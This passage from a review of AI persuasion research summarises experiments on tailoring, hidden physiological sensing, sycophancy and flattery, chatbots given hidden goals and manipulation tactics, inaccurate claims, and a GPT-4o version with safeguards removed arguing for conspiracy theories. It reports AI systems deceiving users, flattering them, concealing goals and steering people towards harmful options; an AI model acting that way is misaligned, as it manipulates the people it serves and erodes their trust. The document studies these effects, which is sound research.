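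One result that seems to favour tailoring may be due to chance. Among supporters of Rafał Trzaskowski, the ordinary chatbot that argued for him raised people's stated likelihood of voting by 4.4 points compared with the one that argued for his opponent, Karol Nawrocki. This effect was 5.2 points smaller with the unpersonalised chatbots, so it disappeared. But it was also 6.0 points smaller with chatbots that kept the personal information and lost most of their advice on how to persuade. The ordinary chatbot had no such effect on Nawrocki's supporters, which makes a chance result more likely.

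Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, that microtargeted messages on controversial US issues were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Noels and colleagues describe an experiment in which simulated users predicted that personalised chatbots would substantially increase environmentally friendly behaviour, but personalisation made no significant difference when real people talked to the chatbots. Simulations may overstate the effect because a model playing a person with a given profile has little else to respond to.

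### Adapting to heart rate and pupil size

A profile collected before a conversation doesn't show how someone reacts to a particular argument. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, tested whether a chatbot could use bodily signals to adapt mid-conversation. The 24 participants each wore a virtual reality headset with built-in sensors and had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion they held.

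In two of the four conversations, the model received the participant's resting averages for heart rate and pupil size, and how much each had varied during each turn. The researchers instructed it to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and never mention the signals. Participants first had one conversation with the signals and one without, not knowing that the model could read their signals. The researchers then told them and repeated both conditions.

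While the sensing was secret, participants rated the adaptive chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2.33 for the chatbot without sensing. Across all conversations, participants' opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position with sensing than without it, on another seven-point scale (interval 0.06 to 1.07). Opinions moved at least one point towards that position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without.

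These are large differences, but they may have little to do with inferring emotions correctly from body data. The adaptive chatbot had extra instructions as well as extra data. In a preliminary test, judges saw signs of emotional adaptation in 99.6% of comparisons when the model had both, 15.1% when it had only the instructions and 2.8% when it had only the data. The data clearly changed what the model wrote, but nobody checked whether it had inferred the right emotion. Researchers could test whether accuracy mattered by giving some chatbots another person's readings.

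Wei and colleagues also found that the adaptive chatbot asked fewer questions. About 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% for the version without sensing. The adaptive chatbot may have seemed more persuasive because it made its case instead of asking for the participant's view, and any chatbot could make that change without a sensor.

After participants learned about the sensing, the gap in perceived persuasiveness fell from 1.42 points to 0.33. Knowing about the sensors may have made people more critical, but these conversations always came last, so participants may also have been tired or used to the chatbot. The researchers found no evidence that the effect on opinions differed before and after disclosure. The study had only 24 participants, so its results are best treated as a reason to run a larger experiment.

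### Are demographics the wrong traits?

In a 2024 experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts, GPT-4 tailored political messages using up to ten demographic attributes, but these messages persuaded people no better than untailored ones. Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, two of the researchers behind the personality studies, argued in response that tailoring added little because the model had barely tailored the messages and because demographics are too crude to be useful.

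Yazan and colleagues summarise the argument that tailoring a message to a trait should not help unless that trait matters to the person. A 40-year-old woman who rarely thinks of herself in terms of her age or gender has little reason to prefer a message for women of 40. Her personality and moral values may have more influence on what persuades her. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026) reports a similar example from Teeny, in which an advertiser might show a fantasy film to a science fiction fan because the genres seem alike, without knowing that this person dislikes dragons and elves.

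In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) accept that their messages were only slightly tailored, and say that better models or methods might find an effect. They reject the second objection, arguing that age, race, gender and party strongly influence political attitudes, and that campaigns have this information but rarely have voters' personality scores. They also point out that they measured changes in attitude in a large randomised experiment, unlike several of the studies that Teeny and Matz cite.

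Tailoring messages to psychological traits seems to produce positive results more often than tailoring them to demographics. But *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on AI persuasion and deception, warns that the two groups of studies differ in too many other ways to show that psychological traits work better. Researchers who tested personality often asked people to rate messages, while those who tested demographics more often measured changes of opinion. Tailoring to demographics has also worked in some studies. *Tailored Truths* cites research by Tappin and colleagues in which choosing messages by a few demographic traits was 70% more effective than giving everyone the single best message.

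The *Science* study is harder for Teeny and Matz to explain because its chatbots had more than demographics. They also had participants' views on the issue and the reasons for them, in the participants' own words, yet tailoring still added less than a point. The poor result of the study's moral reframing prompt is weaker evidence against them, because the model had to infer each person's values. An experiment that measured people's moral values first and gave the results to the chatbot would be a fairer test of the theory.

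The models in these experiments had far less information about users than a commercial chatbot can collect. Teeny points out in Kellogg Insight that people often write to chatbots as if to a confidant. Months of such conversations might reveal which arguments someone finds convincing, which a demographic survey or short personality test can't do. But Teeny also expects that too much tailoring could seem invasive and make people less receptive.

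### Why tailoring may add so little

Tailoring works only if different people respond best to different arguments, and even then the gain can be small. Suppose half the voters in a city drive. An argument about traffic jams moves drivers by 10 points and non-drivers by 8, while an argument about clean air moves drivers by 6 and non-drivers by 9. If a chatbot uses the traffic argument for everyone, the average effect is 9 points. If it gives each group its best argument, the average rises only to 9.5. If it mistakenly gives each group the other's best argument, the average falls to 7.

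These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a strong generic argument leaves little for tailoring to add, and why a wrong guess can reduce persuasion more than a right one increases it, as seemed to happen with GPT-4.5's charity posts. A chatbot that can present a dozen facts in one conversation has even less need to choose between arguments, since it can make both and let the person respond to the more convincing one.

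Short messages might help to explain why tailoring had larger effects in two of the experiments. Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, and Wei and colleagues limited their chatbot to two sentences per reply. A persuader with so little space has to choose its points carefully, so information about the person could be more useful. Brevity cannot be the whole explanation, though, because people rated GPT-4.5's tailored charity posts no higher than its generic ones, and those posts were limited to 280 characters.

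A second explanation is that any conversation already adapts to the user. In the *Science* study, even a chatbot without personal information read everything the participant wrote, so if someone said they opposed a policy because of its cost, it could answer that objection. The figure of 0.43 points therefore measures only what advance information adds, not the effect of responding to what the user says.

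Removing that responsiveness is difficult. In the Polish experiment, Lin and colleagues had to forbid the chatbot from adjusting its content or tone to the participant's reactions, but they still told it to acknowledge each message briefly so the conversation would not seem abrupt. A participant who received a polite acknowledgement and then a general argument may still have felt the chatbot was listening.

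If responsiveness hides the benefit of tailoring, the benefit should be easier to see in single written messages, which cannot respond to the reader. The evidence is weak. Hackenburg and Margetts found no gain from tailoring such messages to demographics, and Caffier and colleagues found a gain in only one of their two experiments. Responsiveness may therefore partly explain why tailoring has a small effect in conversations, but the limited value of the information researchers gave the models probably matters too. To separate the two explanations, an experiment could give some chatbots a detailed profile of the user and others none, then let half of each group respond freely while the other half deliver arguments fixed in advance.

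## Do warmth, flattery and human-likeness make a model more persuasive?

Warmth, flattery and human-like cues can make people like a chatbot more and sometimes trust it more, but there is little evidence that they help it change anyone's mind. Agreeing with users has a clearer effect on their beliefs, though it mostly makes them surer of what they already think. Researchers often group several of these features under "sycophancy", which makes it hard to tell which one caused a result.

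### Three features that researchers often combine

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she skipped her brother's birthday dinner after an argument. Each invented reply in the table shows one feature.

| Feature | Invented reply | How it might persuade |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly manner | "Thank you for telling me about this. He was probably hurt, so I'd apologise." | She likes the chatbot and is readier to rely on it |
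| Agreement | "Staying away was reasonable. You don't owe him an apology." | She has nothing to argue against, and may count the agreement as evidence |
| Human-like cues | "I'm Maya, and I've fallen out with my own brother. He was probably hurt, so I'd apologise." | She senses a person behind the words and responds as she would to a friend |

The friendly reply tells her she was wrong, while the agreeing reply takes her side without being friendly. Either reply can also flatter her, because a chatbot can praise her for asking without taking a view on the dinner.

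In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) varied GPT-4o's tone separately from whether it agreed with the user. They had 224 Americans each discuss self-driving cars with one of four versions of the model. Two versions praised the participant, and two kept a neutral, professional tone. Within each pair, one version argued for whatever view the participant expressed, and the other kept presenting both sides.

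Praise gave participants a stronger sense of social presence, the feeling that someone is there (4.10 compared with 3.56 on a scale from 1 to 7), which was associated with greater trust. Agreement reduced reactance, the irritation and fault-finding people show when they feel steered. But a chatbot that both praised and agreed seemed insincere. Agreement raised the neutral chatbot's authenticity rating from 3.71 to 4.09 but lowered the flattering chatbot's from 4.03 to 3.55. Rehani and colleagues similarly found that readers put less trust in chatbots that seemed eager to please.

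Sun and Wang's experiment was a weak test of praise, because participants rated the flattering versions only 0.16 points more complimentary than the neutral ones. It also provides little evidence about persuasion. Average attitudes to self-driving cars did not change significantly, but a chatbot that agrees with everyone pushes supporters and sceptics in opposite directions, so its effects could cancel out.

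### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran larger experiments on agreement. They first found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models endorsed the poster's behaviour 51% of the time.

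They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In each one, an AI either endorsed what a person had done in a dispute or disapproved of it. The table shows how much participants' answers, on scales from 1 to 7, differed when the AI endorsed the action rather than disapproved of it.

| Experiment | Participants | What they did | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
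|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 804 | Read a warm or machine-like reply about an imagined dispute | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Source | 801 | Read a reply about an imagined dispute, supposedly from an AI or a person | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat | 800 | Discussed a real dispute of their own over eight turns | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Endorsement also made participants less likely to apologise or admit fault in letters to the other person in the dispute (50% did so after an endorsing reply, compared with 75% after a disapproving one). Yet participants preferred the AI that took their side. They trusted its competence and integrity 6 to 9% more, and in the style and live chat experiments they were 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions.

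Changing only the style had no significant effect on whether participants thought they were in the right or wanted to make amends. The warm replies used emotion, informality and personal connection, and the machine-like ones did not. Cinoo Lee, one of the researchers, told reporters that the effect is "really about what the AI tells you about your actions", according to ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated*. There is weak evidence that endorsement increased trust in the AI's integrity less when the reply was warm, which resembles Sun and Wang's result.

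This experiment was a limited test of warmth, because participants read only one reply about an imagined dispute and had little time to come to like the chatbot. The warm style also combined friendliness with human-like cues, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of those two features.

The source experiment casts doubt on the idea that human-likeness persuades by increasing trust. Participants who thought a person had written the reply rated their trust in the writer's integrity about a point higher and were more willing to return. But endorsement influenced participants' judgement of the dispute no more when they thought the writer was a person than when they thought it was an AI.

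Cheng and colleagues had no group without advice, so they could not tell how much of the gap came from endorsement making people surer of themselves and how much from disapproval persuading them that they were wrong. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared an agreeing AI with a neutral one in an experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, the agreeing AI had not led people to blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. These outcomes are not quite the same as those Cheng and colleagues measured, and Cheng and colleagues found that people often take a neutral reply as approval. Even so, disapproval may account for a good part of the effect in the live chat.

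### Why agreement can mislead a rational person

People may enjoy agreement because it flatters them, but it can mislead even someone with no wish to be told they are right. Batista and Griffiths (2026) show this in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief in light of evidence.

Suppose a commuter is trying to decide whether a bus route is reliable. On an unreliable route 80% of buses run late, and on a reliable one 20% do. After a bad week she puts the probability that the route is unreliable at 60%, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. In fact, it is reliable. She tells a chatbot her suspicion and asks for examples of past journeys. After each example, Bayes' rule gives

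New odds = old odds × (chance of the example if unreliable ÷ chance if reliable)

A bus is four times as likely to be late on an unreliable route as on a reliable one, so each late journey multiplies her odds that the route is unreliable by four, and each punctual one divides them by four. If the chatbot picked journeys at random, four in five would be punctual and she would soon discover her mistake. A sycophantic chatbot picks them as if her suspicion were correct, so four in five are late. After one late journey her odds are 6 to 1 (86%), and after two they are 24 to 1 (96%). Her arithmetic is correct and every journey the chatbot mentions may be real. Her only mistake is assuming that what she told the chatbot didn't affect which journeys it picked.

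Suppose 100 commuters have the same evidence, and 60 tell the chatbot that the route is unreliable while 40 say it is reliable. The chatbot gives each an example chosen to suit their view. On average, 56 hear about a late bus and raise their estimate of the chance that the route is unreliable to 86%, while the other 44 hear about a punctual one and lower theirs to 27%. The average estimate is still exactly 60%. With random examples, it would fall to 39%, which is closer to the truth. Batista and Griffiths prove more generally that agreeable examples leave the average belief of such a group unchanged, while each person tends to become surer of whatever they first said.

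To test this with people, Batista and Griffiths adapted a puzzle the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. They told 557 participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule. GPT-5.1 then showed them further sequences over three rounds, and in each round they guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but a natural first guess is that they go up by two. The sequence 8, 10, 12 fits both that guess and the rule, while 2, 8, 14 fits only the rule.

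| How the AI chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The effect on confidence is clear, and an ordinary chatbot produced much the same result as one instructed to confirm people's guesses. The evidence on discovery is less clear, because chance could explain the difference between sequences that fitted the guess and those that contradicted it. More people also dropped out before the final confidence rating when the sequences were random (16%) than when they fitted the guess (2%), which could distort the comparison between those groups.

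A fifth version of the AI had instructions to validate participants' thinking and make them feel intelligent, but none on how to choose sequences. With this version, 11.8% of participants found the rule, no worse than with the ordinary chatbot. In this puzzle, the AI's choice of examples could mislead people without any extra flattery.

### Reinforcing a view and changing it

The rational analysis explains how agreement makes people more certain, but most persuasion experiments measure movement towards a position that the researchers chose. A chatbot that agrees with everyone moves people in different directions. Suppose half of a group starts at 30 on a scale of 0 to 100 and the other half at 70, and that agreement moves them to 25 and 75. Everyone has become more extreme, but the average is still 50, so the usual measure would show no persuasive effect. To detect the change, researchers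 have to measure the gap between the two halves.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) did this with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger and whether to support a public policy. Participants first indicated which way they were leaning. For each decision, the researchers then randomly assigned them to talk with an ordinary chatbot, talk with a more sycophantic one or have no conversation.

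The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It gave 63% more arguments for the participant's initial leaning than against it, and it was agreeable and flattering in all 30 tasks. But the conversations narrowed the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart.

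But the more sycophantic chatbot narrowed the gap less than the ordinary one did, leaving it not clearly different from the gap without any conversation. Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that agreement pushes people towards their initial leaning, but the useful information in ordinary AI advice outweighs this effect. Participants who used the ordinary chatbot also made more accurate decisions in tasks with a correct answer.

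In the number puzzle, participants had no evidence except the sequences that the AI chose, which may explain the apparent contradiction with this result. In the decision experiment, the chatbot gave about five arguments against a person's leaning for every eight in favour. People have usually already thought of the arguments for their own side, so a few opposing arguments may add more than a longer list of supporting ones. A chatbot that left out all opposing arguments would come closer to the conditions of the rational analysis.

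Agreeing with a user helps persuade them towards a fixed position if they already lean that way, and hinders it if they do not. A chatbot meant to win over opponents therefore cannot do so by agreeing with them on the main question, but it could agree on smaller points or use a sympathetic tone while arguing against them.

### Sounding agreeable while arguing the other side

In a voice experiment reported in *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 people in the UK to rate how far feminism had gone, from 0 (not far enough) to 10 (too far). Some then spoke with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes. The researchers had instructed it to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough, to maintain that it had gone too far, or to take no particular stance. They did not tell it to persuade anyone. A control group recorded their own views without talking to an AI.

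The "not far enough" chatbot moved opinions 0.96 points towards its position compared with the control group, and the "too far" chatbot moved them 0.38 points towards its own. The chatbot without an assigned stance moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough". The "not far enough" chatbot had a larger effect on people who initially disagreed with it, so it was changing views and not just strengthening them.

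All three also accommodated their users. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated the transcripts and found sycophancy in 98% of conversations without an assigned stance and in about 87% of those with either stance. It was told to count a conversation as sycophantic if the chatbot softened or deflected its disagreement so much that the user's opinion went effectively unchallenged. A chatbot could therefore be rated sycophantic while still arguing for the other side. Dönmez and Falenska found a similar pattern in text models, whose counterarguments often opened by expressing understanding of the user's view.

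Frantzi and colleagues found no association between sycophancy and opinion change. Participants in sycophantic conversations felt that the AI was more aligned with them and more persuasive, and they enjoyed the conversation more. If this pattern holds, an agreeable manner makes a chatbot seem more persuasive without changing more opinions, and studies that ask people how persuasive they found a chatbot would overstate the effect of warmth.

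But the evidence for "no effect" is weak. Only about one conversation in ten lacked sycophancy, so there was little to compare the others with. The estimated association was −0.05 points, with a margin of error of about half a point, which is larger than the effect of the "too far" chatbot. The estimate also pools chatbots that argued in opposite directions, so if sycophancy made each one more persuasive, the two effects could partly cancel out. And because the researchers did not assign sycophancy at random, people who were already enjoying the conversation may have prompted the AI to be more sycophantic.

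The chatbots' arguments differed more than their manner. The "not far enough" chatbot offered evidence in 98% of its conversations and responded to the reasoning of 83% of the people who disagreed with it. The figures for the "too far" chatbot were 88% and 25%, and it hedged and changed the subject much more often. Participants still rated the two as about equally persuasive, although their actual effects differed. That difference fits the evidence that chatbots persuade largely through information, but good arguments for one side of this question may also be harder to find.

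The experiment shows that spoken conversations with an AI can change opinions, but it does not show that voice is more persuasive than text, because every participant who talked to the AI did so by voice.

### Human-like behaviour over several weeks

Longer experiments on human-like chatbots mainly measure attachment, trust and the wish to keep talking. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest, in which 2,028 UK adults talked with a version of Llama-3.1-70B every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation. Participants discussed either personal matters or UK policy.

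The researchers varied how much the model behaved as if it wanted a relationship, for example by claiming to have emotions and experiences of its own and by confiding in the user. They controlled the strength of this behaviour by training a steering vector, a set of numbers that they could add to the model's internal activity to increase the behaviour or subtract to reduce it.

On scales of 0 to 100, people who talked to relationship-seeking models felt 10.3 points more understood than those who talked to relationship-avoiding ones, and 6.0 points sadder when conversations ended. They also saw the AI as more like a friend and less like a tool, by 14.5 points, but rated it no more helpful. The relationship-seeking models' advantage in engagement fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth. Attachment faded less than enjoyment, and about 23% of participants wanted the AI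 more over time while liking it less. This pattern was more common with the relationship-seeking models.

The moderately relationship-seeking version produced the strongest attachment and the most intense one put people off, so more human-likeness was not always better. A persuader runs a similar risk to the one in Sun and Wang's experiment, where adding one friendly signal to another made the chatbot seem fake.

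The cues also made the chatbot seem more personalised. Even among chatbots with no memory of earlier conversations, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 13.2 points more personalised than the others. Giving the chatbot a memory had little effect on most outcomes.

After four weeks, people in the study who had talked to relationship-seeking versions of the chatbot were 4.9 points more inclined to believe that AI is actually conscious. This effect did not appear after a single conversation. The chatbot's behaviour could have suggested this belief without any argument, so the result does not show that someone who sees a chatbot as a friend will find its case for a tax or a medicine more convincing.

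Of the study's measures, reliance is the closest to ordinary persuasion. It covers acting on the AI's advice, using its information and wanting to discuss problems with it. Relationship-seeking behaviour raised reliance by 2.7 points, much less than it raised the feeling of being understood.

Ibrahim and colleagues studied the effect of agreement in a three-week experiment with 1,364 Americans. Participants either had no AI or discussed personal matters every other day with an AI that affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them. All three versions had the same instructions about tone, so the comparison isolates the effect of agreement better than most studies do.

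People with the agreeing AI felt more understood and reported stronger intentions to act on its advice. By the end, they were almost as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than people with the neutral AI (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7). But they were no more certain of their own perspectives. The rational analysis predicts that certainty grows as confirming evidence accumulates, but an AI that only tells people they are right may give them little they would count as evidence.

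When 500 people tried all three versions without labels, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the agreeing one, mainly because they felt it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. But Conlon and Schwardmann found that people enjoyed their extra-sycophantic chatbot less than the ordinary one and thought it less useful, so people may want some agreement but not too much.

Which chatbot people choose could matter for persuasion, even though choosing a chatbot is not the same as believing it. The petition experiments suggested that a campaign's main obstacle may be getting people to talk to its chatbot. If users return to an agreeable chatbot more often and are more willing to act on what it tells them, it could have more influence over a year without being more convincing in any one conversation.

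## Do manipulation, falsehood and control over the options make a model more persuasive?

Experiments only partly support the assumption that a chatbot becomes more persuasive by frightening people, lying to them or controlling how they see their options. This assumption is one reason people tend to fear these methods more than flattery or taking the user's side. Telling a model to use manipulative tactics adds little to its effect, and falsehoods seem to help mainly when a model has to argue for something untrue. But a model that describes a set of options can greatly change which one people choose.

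### Telling a model to manipulate

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Each participant considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. In the policy experiments, participants rated a proposal such as allowing the police to use live facial recognition. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they chose between a more effective supplement and a safer one.

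About a third of the participants read cards that favoured one side. The others talked with a chatbot that had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. Half of these chatbots were instructed to use particular manipulative cues. The other half had no such instructions and were told not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.

The researchers then gave participants a chance to act on their opinions. Depending on the subject, they could sign a petition, ask to speak to an adviser, or put bonus money towards a campaign group, an investment fund or a supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements did not exist, but participants learned this only at the end.

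To measure propensity, the researchers used another language model to search the policy conversations for the eight cues in their test. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies from chatbots told to manipulate, and in 8.8% of replies from chatbots given a hidden goal but not told to manipulate. The most common cues were appeals to fear, attacks on an out-group and appeals to guilt.

These rates are approximate. The judge model labelled about 95% of clear examples correctly, but it matched ordinary raters on only 57% of harder cases. Experts who labelled a few of the harder cases agreed with the judge only slightly more than chance, and with the ordinary raters no more than chance.

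The table shows the efficacy results as the share of participants in each group. Among people who were neutral or already leaned towards the chatbot's side, "Strengthened" is the share who moved at least half of the remaining distance towards it, for example from 60 to 80. Among people who started on the other side, "Switched" is the share who crossed the midpoint. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference between the two kinds of chatbot.

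| Subject | Outcome | Cards | Hidden goal only | Told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy | Switched | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy | Signed a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy | Donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance | Strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49%\* |
| Finance | Switched | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance | Asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
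| Finance | Invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health | Strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59%\* |
| Health | Switched | 46% | 41% | 55%\* |
| Health | Asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health | Paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The two kinds of chatbot differed significantly on only three of the twelve outcomes, none of which concerned policy. Policy was the only subject for which the researchers measured manipulative cues, and the explicit instructions had more than tripled the rate of cues there. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that more manipulative cues do not necessarily make a model more successful.

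That careful wording is right, because the chatbot told to manipulate did at least slightly better on all twelve outcomes. The outcomes are not independent, since the same people supplied opinions and actions, but the pattern suggests a small benefit. The study could easily have failed to detect a benefit of that size. Among people who started on the other side of a policy question, the two chatbots differed by about three points, with a margin of error of about six.

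Many people in the less manipulative group also encountered some manipulation. If manipulative cues were spread evenly across replies, a conversation with five replies would contain at least one cue 84% of the time with explicit instructions and 37% of the time without them. The cues probably cluster in some conversations, so the true figures may be lower. The experiment compares more manipulation with less, so it cannot show how a chatbot that never manipulated anyone would have performed.

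Explicit instructions had their clearest advantage in health, where the share of people who switched rose from 41% to 55%. This may be because the instructions produced a better conversation, rather than because of manipulation. Participants rated the health chatbot's knowledge at 2.8 out of 5 when it had only a hidden goal and 3.3 when it had explicit instructions, while both policy chatbots scored above 4. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that built-in safeguards on medical topics made the health conversations stiff and repetitive. The explicit instructions also omitted the ban on misinformation, so the chatbot may have made bolder claims.

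### Do some manipulative cues work better than others?

Akbulut and colleagues also checked whether people changed their minds more often in conversations that contained a particular cue. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in beliefs and behaviour. Attacks on an out-group were associated with more change in beliefs, as were attempts to make users doubt their surroundings, such as the news media or other institutions.

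These results are correlations, because the researchers did not assign individual cues at random. A chatbot might appeal to guilt when a user keeps resisting, so guilt appeals could be linked to less persuasion without causing it. Similarly, some policies offer an obvious villain, such as corrupt middlemen in a debate about farm subsidies, and people may be easier to persuade about those policies for other reasons. The researchers also did not correct for the number of tests they ran. Eight cues and four outcomes would give 32 tests, of which one or two would look significant by chance.

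It is still plausible that guilt and fear backfire. A user who feels accused can argue back or stop listening, while blame directed at somebody else does not make the user defensive. An experiment could test this by allowing each chatbot only one cue, though earlier attempts to isolate a single tactic suggest that the model would probably use others too.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared giving GPT-4o a hidden goal with giving it a hidden goal and a list of tactics. The 233 participants imagined themselves in situations such as buying a fitness tracker or falling out with a close friend. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with the model for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

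In the emotional situations, participants switched to a harmful option in 12.8% of cases with a neutral chatbot and in 42.3% with one that had a hidden goal of promoting a harmful option. The rate was almost the same, 41.5%, when the chatbot with the hidden goal was also given a list of established manipulation tactics. In the purchasing situations, the rate was about 60% with either manipulative chatbot.

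The list of tactics may have added nothing because the model could already devise its own. Even without the list, its instructions told it to consider each participant's vulnerabilities and choose a strategy. The experiment therefore shows that a model with a harmful goal does not need to be given manipulative tactics, but it does not show that such tactics are useless. The choices were also hypothetical, and people may be more careful with their own money and friendships.

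The list did make participants more suspicious of the chatbot. In the purchasing situations, 28.9% of participants mentioned signs of a hidden motive, without being asked about motives, when the chatbot had the list, compared with 13.2% when it did not. The chatbot with the list mostly used agreeable tactics. In the emotional situations, it tried to make the user feel good in 45.8% of its replies and used guilt in only 5.1%.

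*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that manipulative strategies did not correlate with the size of belief change in 1,035 conversations between people and language models. By contrast, *When LLMs Manipulate* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2026), a small experiment with 120 participants, found that appeals to authority and urgency raised a "vulnerability" score. But the score mixes compliance with trust and emotional reactions, and the paper gives two different values, 0.71 and 0.90, for the score's correlation with the intensity of manipulation.

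### Differences between subjects and countries

Compared with the cards, Gemini was most effective in finance and least effective in health. When Gemini was told to manipulate, the odds that it would strengthen someone's preference were 4.76 times the odds for the cards in finance, 1.46 times in policy and 1.04 times in health.

Differences between the cards explain much of this ranking. The chatbot strengthened the preferences of 59% of participants in health and 49% in finance. But the health cards did so for 58%, almost as many as the chatbot, while the finance cards did so for only 17%. The researchers presented the health cards as reviews from other users and the finance cards as the views of analysts, and participants may have found the reviews easier to relate to. Finance did come first by either measure for switching sides, so the subject probably matters too. A conversation may be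 especially helpful with an unfamiliar investment, because people can ask what the terms mean.

Results also differed significantly between India and the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, but between the UK and the US in only 5 of 12. In policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to act on their opinions, even though fewer of them had strengthened those opinions.

These comparisons combined people who talked with a chatbot and people who read cards, so they show that the three populations change their minds and act at different rates, not that AI is more persuasive in one country than another. To show that, the researchers would have to measure the gap between the chatbot and card groups in each country and compare those gaps. The policies, the amounts of money and some of the funds also differed between countries.

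### More facts, less accuracy

The tactics discussed so far rely mainly on feelings and social pressure, but a model can also mislead people about the facts. The *Science* study offers the most evidence on this, because Hackenburg and colleagues checked the accuracy of the claims they had counted. GPT-4o with web search rated each claim from 0 to 100, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers. The researchers treated claims rated above 50 as accurate, and 81% of claims met that threshold.

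The information prompt, the most persuasive of the eight, made the models less accurate. The share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. For GPT-4.5, it fell from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another.

Other changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. Using the reward model to choose the most persuasive draft reduced accuracy by 2.2 points in open models. Training those models to imitate successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points but did not clearly make them more persuasive.

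Among open models given the same conversational training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Models became more persuasive but less accurate mainly when developers or researchers changed how they argued.

One explanation is that false claims persuade better than true ones, perhaps because an invented statistic can be as dramatic as the argument requires. Another is that inaccuracy is a by-product of making many claims. A model that has to give two dozen facts about a minor policy may run out of well-known ones and start to guess. The figures for GPT-4o fit the second explanation, because the information prompt more than doubled its number of claims and increased both accurate and inaccurate ones. At the accuracy rates above, it made about 16 accurate and 10 inaccurate claims per conversation with that prompt, compared with at most 8 accurate and 2 inaccurate claims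 without it.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested the first explanation by telling one model, Llama-3.1-405B, to use fabricated information. The model's persuasive effect was 0.73 points lower than with the ordinary information prompt, a difference that chance could explain. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points, so the experiment could not show how persuasive a much more dishonest chatbot would be.

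The researchers also compared all the experimental conditions, adjusting for the total number of claims, and found that conditions with more inaccurate claims were not significantly more persuasive. This suggests that a false claim is about as persuasive as a true one.

The false claims may still have helped to persuade, even if they were a by-product of the search for more material. If listeners cannot tell false claims from true ones, each false claim adds to the apparent weight of evidence just as a true one would. A model that had run out of accurate facts would then be less persuasive if it had to leave the false ones out.

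### Arguing for something untrue

Most political positions have some true facts in their favour, so a model can argue for them without lying. This is harder with conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each participant then talked with a model that argued for or against the theory, and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A fact-check found that about 91% of the theories were false.

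The first three experiments used different versions of GPT-4o: one with its safeguards removed, one as OpenAI supplied it, and one told to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The table shows the share of claims rated false when the model argued for a theory, and the average change in belief.

| Version of GPT-4o | False claims when arguing for the theory | Rise in belief when arguing for it | Fall in belief when arguing against it |
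|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 26.5% | 13.6 points | 12.1 points |
| Ordinary | 22.8% | 11.9 points | 12.9 points |
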